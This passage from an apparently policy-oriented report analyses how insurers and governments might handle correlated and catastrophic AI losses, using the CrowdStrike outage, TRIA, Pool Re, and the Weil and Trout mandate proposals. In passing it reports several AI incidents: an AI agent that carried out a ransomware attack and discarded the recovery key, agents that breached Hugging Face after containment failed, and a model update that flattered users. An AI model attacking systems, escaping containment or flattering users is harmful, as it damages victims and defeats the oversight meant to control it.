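| Application or tool | A bug reaches every customer | Researchers found a flaw affecting all agents on Salesforce's Agentforce that could leak customer data |
| Model provider | A bad update reaches every application that uses the model | OpenAI reversed a 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, a week after releasing it |
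| Weakness common to most models | One attack works against all of them | Demonstrations, but no major loss |
| Agents interacting | Agents repeat and amplify one another's errors | Experiments and small incidents |

Unlike the others, a legal change may expose businesses to claims even if their AI systems stay the same. Using several models does not protect them against it.

In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum add government action to the possible causes of correlated losses. They work for CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers. They sort AI losses into six "event families", one of which covers failures in the AI supply chain, including the withdrawal of a model. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model three days after release, and the model did not return until 1 July. A withdrawal like this can disrupt every business that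 depends on the model, even if the model has been working properly.

The same fault can also lead to claims under several kinds of policy. Suppose a model starts giving wrong answers after an update. A clinic might claim on its malpractice policy, an employer might face a discrimination claim, and a listed company's shareholders might sue its directors. An insurer that covers all three could have an acceptable exposure in each department but far too much in total.

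Insurers may struggle to find these connections. Laux and colleagues explain that an outside scan may show that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's model, but cannot easily show how. A clinic that writes newsletters with Claude and one that checks prescriptions with it could look the same in such a scan. The insurer can ask how a company uses the model, but the answer may soon be out of date.

Attackers can also create correlated losses among businesses that use no AI. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it believed to be the first ransomware attack carried out from start to finish by an AI agent. According to Artzt and deVadoss, the agent took more than 600 actions and corrected its mistakes within seconds. It also discarded the key needed to recover the victim's data, so paying a ransom would not have helped. It got in through a flaw that the software's maker had already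 fixed and login details that nobody had changed. Both weaknesses are common, so someone could cheaply repeat the attack against thousands of companies.

### What insurers paid after the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

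The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and expected cyber insurance to cover 10% to 20% of this ($540 million to $1.08 billion). CyberCube put the cost to cyber insurers worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts losses across the whole American economy, not just the largest companies, at "some tens of billions". The total loss is therefore uncertain, but insurers evidently paid only a small part of it.

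Policy terms explain much of the difference. Cyber policies commonly pay for lost business only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, and many set a lower limit for failures at a supplier. Suppose a company loses $1 million an hour for 20 hours. If its policy has a ten-hour waiting period and a $5 million limit for supplier failures, the insurer pays $5 million of the $20 million loss. Many smaller businesses had no cyber insurance.

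An outage at a model provider might do less damage than CrowdStrike's update did. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that most application developers have a second provider ready to take over. Model providers also run several families of models that tend to fail in different ways.

A model that keeps running but gives wrong answers could be more dangerous than one that crashes. CrowdStrike's customers could see that their computers had crashed, but an AI agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible errors, and its users won't switch to a backup until someone notices them. If 10,000 clinics used a model that occasionally gave the wrong dose, patients could be harmed for months before anyone connected the cases.

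Insurers might pay a larger share of the harm from a faulty medical model than they paid after CrowdStrike's update. Most of the CrowdStrike damage was policyholders' own lost business, which their insurance covered only after a waiting period. Liability insurance would cover claims by others, such as an injured patient's claim against a clinic, and these have no waiting period.

### The $100 billion catastrophe scenario

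*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which AIUC published in July 2026, gives the best-known figure for an AI catastrophe. It suggests that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce American output by several trillion dollars over five years. Most of the loss would come from the reaction, as insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI, regulators intervened and investors sold.

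The $100 billion is an assumption, not the result of a model that estimates how often such a disaster might occur. Rosanes likewise calls it a risk scenario, not a forecast, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. To calculate a premium from it, an insurer would also need to know the probability of the disaster. At one chance in 100 a year, expected direct damage would be $1 billion a year, and at one in 10,000 it would be $10 million.

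The estimate of several trillion dollars relies partly on earlier scenarios for very large cyberattacks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also compares an AI disaster with the attacks of 11 September 2001, but its figures for those attacks suggest a much smaller effect. In 2026 dollars, it puts the loss of life and property at $56 billion and the total cost, including lost output, at about $150 billion, which is less than three times the direct loss. At the same ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would bring the total cost to about $270 billion.

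An AI disaster could have a larger multiplier. AI companies have accounted for roughly three-quarters of the returns on large American shares since late 2022, so a loss of confidence in AI could affect the whole stock market. Federal intervention also limited the damage after 2001. These are good reasons to expect losses above $270 billion, but they do not show that losses would reach the trillions. Much of the extra loss would come from falling share prices and cancelled investment. Victims usually cannot sue for such losses, and liability insurers would not cover them.

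Several people behind the estimate have a commercial interest in it. Trout, the lead author, and some of his co-authors work for AIUC. Others work for insurers, for Aon, or for Moody's, which sells risk models. One co-author works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, but neither company necessarily endorses the estimate. According to the report's disclaimer, co-authors worked on particular sections, and only Trout necessarily endorses all of the report's claims.

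The insurer Allianz Commercial says the AI cases it is tracking could cost the industry about $100 million, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). That is a thousandth of the $100 billion scenario. Based on current claims, AI would not be among commercial insurers' 20 largest causes of loss. Allianz warns that its figure is too low because insurers often record AI losses as cyber, crime or product liability claims. But even with complete records of past claims, insurers would learn little about a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

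### How much money insurers have

At the end of 2024, American property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars and businesses, held about $1.1 trillion in capital beyond what they expected to owe. A $100 billion claim would take about 9% of this. Natural disasters cost insurers worldwide more than $100 billion in 2024 without causing a general collapse, so the industry as a whole could absorb a loss of this size.

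But the $1.1 trillion is spread across many insurers. Each has to pay its own claims, using capital that also backs its home and auto policies. Insurers collect premiums for hurricane risk every year, including years without a major hurricane. They have not collected comparable premiums for AI disasters, since most of their AI exposure is in silent cover.

The worldwide cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to a Munich Re estimate in Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. A $100 billion claim would be nearly seven times that amount. Setting aside $100 billion for such a claim would cost $8 billion a year at an 8% annual cost of capital, more than half of the market's value. Insurers might be able to raise the capital, but customers would have to pay for it every year, even in years without a disaster.

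*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not overwhelm them, and that insurers would offer almost no cover for those above $50 billion. These thresholds are broadly consistent with Trout's figure of about $20 billion for a single company.

Small policies can still add up to more than these thresholds. If 100,000 businesses each have $1 million of cover and the same fault leads all of them to claim the full amount, insurers owe $100 billion. A developer's own liability policy, by contrast, may pay its limit only once for a single error, however many people sue.

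An insurer that pays a business for losses caused by an AI model can sue the developer to recover the money, but it normally has only the rights that the business had. If 10,000 businesses each lose $1 million, and each contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees of $60,000, the insurers pay $10 billion and can recover at most $600 million, or 6%, from the developer.

Parametrix expected insurers to cover 10% to 20% of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage. If they covered the same share of a $100 billion disaster, they would pay $10 billion to $20 billion. They could probably afford this because the victims and uninsured businesses would bear the rest. A law requiring every business that uses AI to carry much more cover would protect more victims, but also increase the total that insurers might owe at once.

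### What limits, variety and reinsurance can do

Insurers mostly manage accumulation with exclusions and low limits. A sublimit is a lower limit for one type of loss within a larger policy. If the insurer in the first example set a sublimit of $100,000 per policy for losses from a shared model fault, its largest payout would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. The price per policy would fall from $89,200 to $8,920, but policyholders would bear the other $9 billion, and some of them would be judgment-proof. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an insurer that excludes such faults cannot enforce the exclusion without adequate records of what the agent did.

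Spreading customers across several models reduces the largest loss without reducing anyone's cover. Suppose the 10,000 customers are divided evenly among three models, each with an independent 1% annual chance of a fault. One fault would cost $3.3 billion. An insurer with enough capital for one fault would fall short only if two models failed in the same year, which would happen about once in 3,400 years. The price per policy would be about $36,000, well below $89,200 but still three and a half times the price with fully independent claims.

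The insurer could encourage this variety with lower premiums. If one customer moved to a model that no other customer used, its claims would no longer coincide with theirs. The insurer would need almost no extra capital for that customer and could charge it close to $10,000.

But that discount would reward the customer for using an unusual model, even if the model was less safe. If the unusual model had a 3% yearly chance of a fault, expected claims would be $30,000. Cover would still cost about a third of what a customer using the popular model would pay, even though the popular model was three times safer. Correlated losses can therefore make premiums a worse guide to safety, even if the insurer has estimated every risk correctly.

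Different models can also share weaknesses. An attack that works against many models could make all three fail together, and the insurer would again owe $10 billion. Fast updates provide some protection, because developers can remove a weakness before criminals use it widely. But an update can also introduce a fault at every customer on the same day, as CrowdStrike's did.

Insurers buy reinsurance to cover their own losses, and it works best when those losses have different causes. A hurricane in Florida does not make an earthquake in Japan more likely. Suppose a reinsurer covers ten insurers, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of a $9 billion loss. With $18 billion, it could pay in full in all but about one year in 9,000. If all ten losses came from a fault in the same AI model, the reinsurer would need $90 billion.

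After a disaster, insurers can also protect themselves by refusing to renew policies. The 11 September attacks cost insurers more than $40 billion, according to Rosanes. Insurers then restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the risk.

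## Terrorism insurance: a government backstop

Until September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies, usually without naming it or charging for it. This is known as silent cover, and most AI cover today is silent too. The attacks of 11 September led to simultaneous claims under property, aviation, workers' compensation and liability policies. The claims totalled more than $40 billion, and reinsurers paid about two-thirds.

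### How terrorism cover disappeared

Reinsurers were the first to withdraw, as many of their contracts ended on 31 December 2001 and the new ones excluded terrorism. Insurers that could no longer pass on the risk asked state regulators to let them exclude it too, and 45 states had agreed by early 2002. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes a similar pattern with AI. By April 2026, state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI.

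The little terrorism cover that remained was expensive. Before the attacks, O'Hare airport in Chicago paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. Afterwards insurers offered it only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year, or 276 times as much per dollar of cover. Nobody could say whether that price was too high or too low, because insurers had only one attack on this scale to study. Terrorists also change their targets when defences improve, and governments keep much of what they know about planned attacks secret.

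The exclusions also put construction projects on hold, because lenders required terrorism insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). The Real Estate Roundtable, which was lobbying for federal help, counted more than $15 billion of delayed or cancelled projects. In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), under which the Treasury pays part of insurers' losses from an attack.

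### How TRIA divides a loss

Commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, but their customers need not buy it, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). In surveys by the broker Marsh, about 60% of companies have typically bought it.

The Treasury pays only if two conditions hold. The Treasury Secretary must certify the attack as an act of terrorism, which requires insured losses of more than $5 million. Insured losses from certified attacks must also exceed $200 million across the industry in that year. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the relevant kinds of insurance in the previous year. Above the deductible the Treasury pays 80% and the insurer 20%. If L is an insurer's losses and P its premiums, and L is larger than the deductible, the federal payment is:

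0.8 × (L − 0.2 × P)

Suppose an attack costs ten insurers $3 billion each, and each earned $5 billion in premiums the year before. Each insurer pays a $1 billion deductible and $400 million of the remaining $2 billion, and the Treasury pays each insurer the other $1.6 billion.

The Treasury must later recover some of this money through surcharges on commercial insurance. It starts with either total losses or a threshold based on insurers' deductibles, whichever is smaller. The table assumes that the threshold is $50 billion. The Treasury then subtracts what insurers paid from their own funds and must collect 140% of the difference.

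| | $30 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deductibles of the ten insurers | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Insurers' 20% share above the deductibles | $4 billion | $18 billion |
| Federal payment | $16 billion | $72 billion |
| Surcharges the Treasury must collect | $22.4 billion | $30.8 billion |

The smaller attack therefore costs taxpayers nothing in the end. The larger one could leave the Treasury $41.2 billion short, although the Treasury may choose to collect more. Businesses that declined terrorism cover pay the surcharge too, and a building's owner pays the same rate whether or not the building was well protected.

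Insurers and the government together pay at most $100 billion a year. If insured losses reached $150 billion, policyholders would receive about two-thirds of their claims, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest.

### A temporary scheme that Congress keeps renewing

Congress intended TRIA to last three years. It has renewed the Act four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and the current version expires at the end of 2027. The renewals moved more of the cost to insurers. In 2003 the deductible was 7% of premiums and the Treasury's share was 90%.

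According to Senator Crapo's office (*Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, 2026), when the Act lapsed at the end of 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with regulators took effect automatically, making terrorism cover effectively unavailable nationwide. Crapo supports renewal, and a lapse of less than two weeks shows little about what insurers would offer if the Act ended permanently. But insurers had evidently prepared to withdraw, even after twelve years in which they could have learned to carry the risk alone.

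Both chambers of Congress voted in 2026 to extend the scheme to 2034. The House passed its bill by 373 votes to 15 in June, and the Senate passed its own by unanimous consent on 28 September. The two bills differed, so Congress still had to agree on a single text (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House bill would raise the certification threshold from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029.

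The House bill would also require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it had begun considering an event for certification, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and nearby businesses waited for a decision that could have affected their claims. It has never certified any attack, so nobody has tested the formula on a real loss.

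### Pool Re charges for its cover

TRIA charges insurers nothing in advance for the US Treasury's promise, but Britain does charge for its backstop. After an IRA bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange in London in April 1992, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in commercial property. The government and insurers responded in 1993 by setting up Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures its members' terrorism losses. It soon faced losses from a second large bomb, at Bishopsgate.

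Members pay Pool Re premiums, which have traditionally been higher for buildings in central London than for those in quieter places. Pool Re uses the fund it has built up to pay claims above its members' own share. If the fund ran out, the Treasury would lend Pool Re the rest, to be repaid from later premiums. In return for this guarantee, Pool Re has since 2015 given the Treasury half of its premium income and a share of any surplus. Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims without having to use the guarantee.

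The Treasury may still be charging the wrong price for its unlimited guarantee against terrorism, because no private company sells one and so there is no market price for comparison. But Pool Re's premiums at least make a building in a likely target area more expensive to insure, and its members build up money before an attack instead of collecting it from everyone afterwards.

### Why no similar scheme followed the pandemic

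Many American insurers added virus exclusions to their commercial property policies after 2006, following the SARS outbreak. When governments closed businesses in 2020, the owners claimed for lost income, and most American courts sided with the insurers. Even policies without the exclusion usually required physical damage to the property.

A House bill that year proposed a pandemic version of TRIA, with a federal share of 95% and a yearly cap of $750 billion. Large insurers opposed it because they thought they could not cover even 5% of such losses, and Congress did not pass it. Congress instead lent businesses about $800 billion through the Paycheck Protection Program and forgave most of the loans, although the businesses had paid no premiums for this help.

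In 2002, lenders insisted on terrorism cover, so exclusions stopped construction at once. Anthropic, by contrast, offered shares to the public while warning that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A shortage of insurance may discourage cautious businesses from using AI, as CSIS fears, but it has not stopped frontier developers from building more powerful models.

### What a free backstop does to care

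A property owner can hire guards or put up barriers against truck bombs, but can do little about whether terrorists attack the city. TRIA therefore weakens few important incentives, although cheaper cover may encourage people to build in places that terrorists are likely to target. An AI developer has far more control, because it decides how to test a model, which computers the model can reach and how well to guard the weights. A building's owner is also usually one of the victims of an attack, while a developer buys liability insurance against harm that it may cause to others.

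Suppose the firm in the earlier example must insure against its 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident, and can halve that chance for $50 million a year. The government offers a backstop on TRIA's terms, and the insurer's deductible is $1 billion. The insurer would pay $4.8 billion of the loss and the government $15.2 billion. Assume that the insurer charges exactly its expected claims and can see whether the firm has bought the safety measure:

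| Backstop | Yearly cost of cover without the measure | With the measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Free | $48 million | $24 million | $24 million |
| Flat fee of $152 million | $200 million | $176 million | $24 million |
| Fee that follows the firm's risk | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |

With a free backstop, the firm would not spend $50 million on a safety measure that saves it $24 million. It would also go ahead with a project that earns it $100 million a year but costs society at least $150 million. A flat fee would stop that project, but if the firm stayed in business, it would still have no reason to buy the safety measure. Charging a fee, as Pool Re does, would therefore not be enough for an AI backstop. The fee would also have to fall when a developer became safer, which is the idea behind risk-priced state indemnity.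 To set such a fee, the government would need to judge each developer's precautions, and it has no more past catastrophes to learn from than insurers have.

TRIA's deductible would also work badly for AI, because it depends on the insurer's size. A specialist AI insurer with $100 million of premiums would have a $20 million deductible. On a $1 billion claim, it would pay $216 million and the government $784 million. An insurer with $5 billion of premiums would pay the whole claim itself. The formula would give the most help to a small specialist, whose inspections might be the main check on the developer. TRIA also covers captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. If an AI scheme did the same, a developer could set up a small captive and pass most of the cost of a catastrophe to taxpayers.

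Even without a backstop, developers would have less incentive to take care if they expected the government to rescue them. The prospect of a bailout or subsidy limits what a company expects to lose, a problem Trout calls charity hazard. Within two weeks of the 2001 attacks, for example, a new law limited airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance, offered them up to $15 billion in grants and loan guarantees, and created a public fund for victims. A government that agreed to a backstop in advance could at least charge developers for it and set safety conditions, which it can't do once the disaster has happened.

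### Who called for an AI backstop in 2026

CSIS made the most detailed proposal in September. It wants Congress to prepare a backstop for catastrophic losses that hit many policyholders at once, but to introduce it in stages. The government would certify an event, and the industry as a whole would bear a first layer of losses before public money became available. CSIS wants its proposed incident database set up first, because Congress would otherwise have to set the amounts for the backstop without loss data. It also accepts that certifying an AI event would be harder than certifying a nuclear accident, because officials might have to decide whether thousands of small errors in different hospitals and banks were one event.

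A free backstop would affect safety from its first day. In the example, it cuts the firm's saving from the safety measure by $76 million a year, even if no accident happens. CSIS argues that if private insurers can cope, the backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing," but that is true only of payments to victims.

Weil would combine a public backstop with compulsory insurance. Developers would have to insure against harms that private insurers can afford to cover, and the government could share the cost of larger ones, as it does under TRIA. He thinks Congress could change TRIA's $100 billion cap to fit the danger. The cap is far below the losses in the worst cases he considers. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 160 times the cap. For such disasters, he would also keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect.

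Some AI industry officials have also called for a federal liability backstop, according to the Hindustan Times, which does not name them or give their terms. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, calls on Congress to enact a much stricter package of licensing, independent safety tests, liability and financial backstops before AI companies sell shares to the public. Its main concern is prevention, since nobody can compensate people for an existential catastrophe.

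Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, makes a more modest proposal. Under TRIA, the federal government already requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter argues that it should do the same for severe AI risks. These estimates could show which insurers would fail if a popular model went wrong. They would provide little information about how likely the model is to go wrong, so they would be more useful for setting a cap or a deductible than a premium.

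The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI needs special help. They argued in May that worries about insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted," because existing policies pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as one did for cyber risk. Their argument is strongest for ordinary business losses, since the cyber market grew by selling many fairly small policies and has never paid a $100 billion claim.

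The Trump administration has put more weight on making developers pay. A free government backstop would weaken the incentive that Bessent and Sacks want to rely on, although they were defending existing liability law, not discussing a backstop. Eastland reports that in October the White House's new AI task force told companies to "remedy any and all harm" from incidents involving their models. Sacks had already rejected a different kind of support in November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal guarantee for the company's borrowing. He said there would be no federal bailout for AI, and OpenAI said it was not seeking a guarantee.

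## Two proposals to make frontier developers insure

A government backstop takes over only where private cover ends, so developers must first be required to buy private cover. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would require frontier developers to insure and would make the insurer the main judge of their safety. Trout would require only a few developers to insure, and only against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they jointly own.

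### Why Weil prefers insurers to paid verifiers

The FRONTIER Act and Connecticut's pilot both rely on licensed verifiers, which developers would typically choose and pay. Weil compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies could choose the agency that would rate their securities most favourably, which gave agencies a reason to be lenient. Developers could likewise look for the most lenient verifier.

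Supporters of verifiers reply that the government can take away a lenient verifier's licence. But officials could spot leniency only by second-guessing the verifier's technical judgments, and Weil points out that a government able to do this would have little need for private verifiers.

Supporters also cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests and certifies products. Fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894 because they had to pay when faulty electrical equipment burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but buyers want UL's mark to be reliable because they are usually the ones a faulty product would hurt. Many victims of a frontier model, however, would not be customers. Weil prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. It rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, even though pedestrians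 don't choose the car.

Under Weil's mandate, an insurer could employ the same kind of specialists as a verifier, or pay an independent firm to test the developer's models. It would need to charge enough to cover claims without losing the customer. It would also have a reason to monitor the developer during the policy, and could require the developer to fix any problems it found to stay covered. The developer would get no protection from lawsuits in return.

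When claims are rare, an insurer that charges too little can take years to learn this from its losses. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion claim, so expected claims are $20 million a year. One insurer estimates this correctly, but another puts the chance at 0.2%, charges $4 million a year and wins the business. The second insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and its estimate will seem right during that time.

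The insurance group AIG had its own money at stake when it sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, but it badly underestimated the risk and needed a federal rescue in 2008. Weil accepts that having money at stake is not enough. He also wants insurers to hold enough capital for the losses they cover, and developers to bear part of each loss.

### Yearly policies that follow the developer

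Weil's policies would last a year and cover everything a developer does, rather than a particular model. He compares them to workers' compensation insurance, for which an employer pays a premium based on its estimated payroll, then settles any difference from the actual payroll at the end of the year. An AI insurer would base its initial premium on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely customers use the models. It would charge more where it had little evidence, so a developer could lower its premium by letting outsiders examine its systems.

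Three kinds of change would lead the insurer to reassess the risk and the price during the year:

- the developer starts training a new frontier model;
- it publishes the weights of a model that customers could previously use only through its own service;
- a model shows abilities beyond those the insurer has evaluated.

Ordinary updates would stay under the existing policy. Reassessing the risk mid-policy would avoid the worst of the problem cyber insurers had with ransomware, when they had to wait for renewal to change their prices. But the developer will usually be the first to notice a new ability, and reporting it could raise the premium. The policy would therefore need to require reporting and penalize the developer for failing to do it. For published weights, the reassessment would also have to come before release, because the developer can't withdraw copies that other people already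 have, even if its premium rises.

### What Weil's premiums would leave out

Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer can be judgment-proof too. An insurer with $20 billion loses all of it whether the harm is $20 billion or $2 trillion, so it has no more financial stake in the harm above $20 billion than a paid auditor does.

He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. The government would still oversee the risks that premiums leave out. Disclosure could alert officials to a danger that worries an insurer's engineers but barely affects its expected claims. However, liability for false statements might encourage insurers to write vaguely, so the law would have to specify what an assessment must contain. Fear of lawsuits had a similar effect after data breaches, when it led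 lawyers to keep investigators from writing reports.

Weil also argues that many precautions against insurable losses reduce the risk of larger disasters. Examples include guarding weights against theft, containing models during tests and monitoring agents. He cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weakened safeguards and failed containment contributed to that breach, and he expects the worst scenarios to involve the same failures. The argument is convincing for an escaped model or stolen weights. It is weaker for precautions that would matter only in a catastrophe too large to insure, because they would save the insurer little or nothing.

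### Trout's liability rule for critical AI occurrences

In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes both compulsory insurance and a new liability rule. The rule would apply to critical AI occurrences, which are "events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses". A law could define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or what they affect (such as a power grid).

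The developer would be strictly liable, although it could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Liability would also be exclusive, so only the developer would have to pay, even if a customer had contributed to the accident. Trout expects developers to be able to prevent such harm at the lowest cost, especially as models act with less human control. Like channelling in the nuclear industry, exclusive liability also keeps one accident from producing claims under several companies' policies.

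Exclusive liability would weaken customers' incentives to use models safely. A hospital that connected a model to its medicine pumps without proper checks would owe nothing if a critical occurrence followed. The developer would therefore have to control such uses through its contracts. Weil and Arnold would instead let developers and their customers divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who have no contract to negotiate.

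Trout would also cap the developer's liability, as Congress did for nuclear operators. He argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that beyond some point more liability leads a company to do less business instead of taking more care. He suggests that this point is around $200 billion, though he offers the figure as an illustration and did not calculate it.

Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, see no need to cap liability. The law can require a fixed amount of cover and leave liability unlimited, so that a rich company's other assets remain available to pay victims. A $200 billion cap would make little difference to Anthropic, which has about $237 billion in cash and short-term investments, but a $20 billion cap would shield most of that money from claims.

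Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability for businesses could harm the people it is meant to protect by greatly increasing the cost of insuring against injury. This objection is stronger when the victims are customers, because they pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices. Strangers harmed by a critical occurrence would usually not have paid for it.

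### Racing, shared research and overconfidence

By December 2025, Trout had concluded that the richest developers could pay a $20 billion judgment. He still wanted a mandate, but now mainly because of three other problems that make developers take too little care.

Developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous. Competition rewards some safety work, such as preventing a chatbot from inventing facts, because customers notice the improvement. It rewards preventing a rare catastrophe much less. Trout cites reports that companies had rushed tests for dangerous abilities, or run them only after release, and that OpenAI had disbanded its team working on how to control future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to be a higher priority.

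An insurer doesn't compete for AI customers, so it can insist on precautions that would put a developer behind its rivals if it took them alone. If all the leading developers must take the same precaution, none of them loses ground to another. But they would still be racing developers outside the mandate, including those in other countries.

Developers also have too little reason to pay for safety research that their rivals can copy. Suppose a method for controlling AI agents costs $60 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million in expected claims. No developer would pay $60 million to save $20 million, but an insurer covering all five would save $100 million. Trout accepts that insurers would not fund speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to their policyholders' current products.

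The third problem is overconfidence. Trout cites research finding that founders of technology startups tend to be unusually optimistic and willing to take risks. In a race, the company that moves fastest is also likely to underestimate the danger most, a form of what economists call the winner's curse. Such a company is unlikely to buy enough insurance by choice, but a compulsory premium makes it pay now for a loss that is distant and uncertain.

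Unlike a shortage of assets, these problems can affect Alphabet or Anthropic as much as a startup. They are also much harder to measure. An outsider can check whether a company has $20 billion, but not how much more carefully it would work without competitors. The evidence on founders comes from startups in general, so it may not describe the people who run frontier developers.

### Why Trout rejects a broad, shallow mandate

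Trout describes two possible mandates. The broad, shallow one would require many developers and businesses that use AI to carry around $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. It would let insurers exclude catastrophes and let companies use pure captives, which insure only their parent company.

Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business, so cover would be available. But they would do little research before selling policies, because they could start small and learn from claims. They would also spread their efforts over many customers, and at best might assign a small working group to catastrophic risks. The largest developers would use their captives. Trout also sees little need to mandate cover for small, frequent accidents, since insurers already sell it and businesses choose to buy it.

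Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers and to specified catastrophes that harm third parties. Each developer would carry at least about $2 billion of cover. Insurers could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or failures that spread among widely used AI agents. They would also need a strong financial rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best.

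He would ban pure captives because they belong to the companies they are supposed to restrain. Even a well-funded captive would have no reason to resist its parent's haste or optimism.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At that price, an insurer with no other costs would break even if it paid the whole limit once every 10 to 17 years. Nuclear sites pay about 0.22% of their limit each year. Trout expects that insurers would not offer cover for limits well above $500 million, so his mandate would need a new insurer.

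He would encourage developers to form a mutual under threat of a joint underwriting association, a pool that regulators can force insurers to join. A mutual would cost its members less because it would return any surplus to them. It could also borrow their engineers, as happens in the nuclear industry. The higher cost of the compulsory pool would give developers a reason to form the mutual.

A mutual would put only modest financial pressure on its members. If five members shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $400 million, or about two days of Anthropic's revenue. A threat to withdraw cover would be far more serious, because a developer without cover would have to stop the work that required it.

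Trout states in his paper that his employer, AIUC, did not fund the research. AIUC sells policies of up to $50 million, so the broad mandate would probably bring it more customers than the narrow one he prefers. His preference doesn't simply follow his employer's interest, but AIUC could still benefit from the narrow mandate, because a new insurer for frontier developers would need the kind of auditing that AIUC already does.

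### How the two proposals differ

Weil doesn't say in the 2026 proposal whether victims would have to prove carelessness. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) favoured strict liability and suggested requiring insurance before companies train or deploy AI systems. For losses too large to insure, Trout (2024) proposed that the government charge developers directly for cover.

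| | Weil | Trout |
|---|---|---|
| Liability rule | None named in 2026; strict in his 2024 article | Strict, exclusive and capped in 2024; strict preferred in 2025 |
| Harm covered | Harm that private insurers can afford to pay for | Specified catastrophes that harm third parties |
| Minimum cover | Set by government, no figure given | About $2 billion or more |
| Insurer | Competing private insurers | One mutual, or a compulsory pool of insurers |
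| Captives | Not discussed | No pure captives |
| State's role | Sets the minimum, checks solvency, oversees extreme risks | Names the catastrophes, pushes developers or insurers to provide cover |

### If the premiums are guesses

Both authors accept that insurers would at first have to rely on judgment. Weil argues that an insurer only needs a price at which it is willing to sell coverage, not the exact probability of a catastrophe. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses, but they could learn from later failures. Frontier developers may cause no catastrophe for decades, even if they are taking serious risks.

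An insurer's guess at the risk can still improve incentives if it is not too far off. In the earlier example, a $50 million safety measure halves a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident. If the insurer covers the full loss and estimates the risk accurately, the measure cuts the premium by $100 million. If the insurer thinks the accident is half as likely as it is, the measure cuts the premium by $50 million and the firm breaks even. If the insurer underestimates the risk any further, the firm has no reason to buy the measure.

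Even if the insurer assessed the risk accurately, that firm would need about $8 billion of cover for the measure to be worthwhile, well above Trout's $2 billion minimum. A developer rich enough to pay the rest of the $20 billion would buy the measure, but mainly to protect its own money.

Trout therefore relies heavily on conditions of cover. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that did not protect its models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The insurer would still have to know that the protection worked, but it would not have to calculate an exact discount for it. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers know enough about AI safeguards to judge whether they work. Trout replies that a government agency would face the same problem, because AI companies have most of the expertise. Engineers on loan to a mutual could help, but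 they would be judging their own employers or their employers' rivals.

### If insurers refuse

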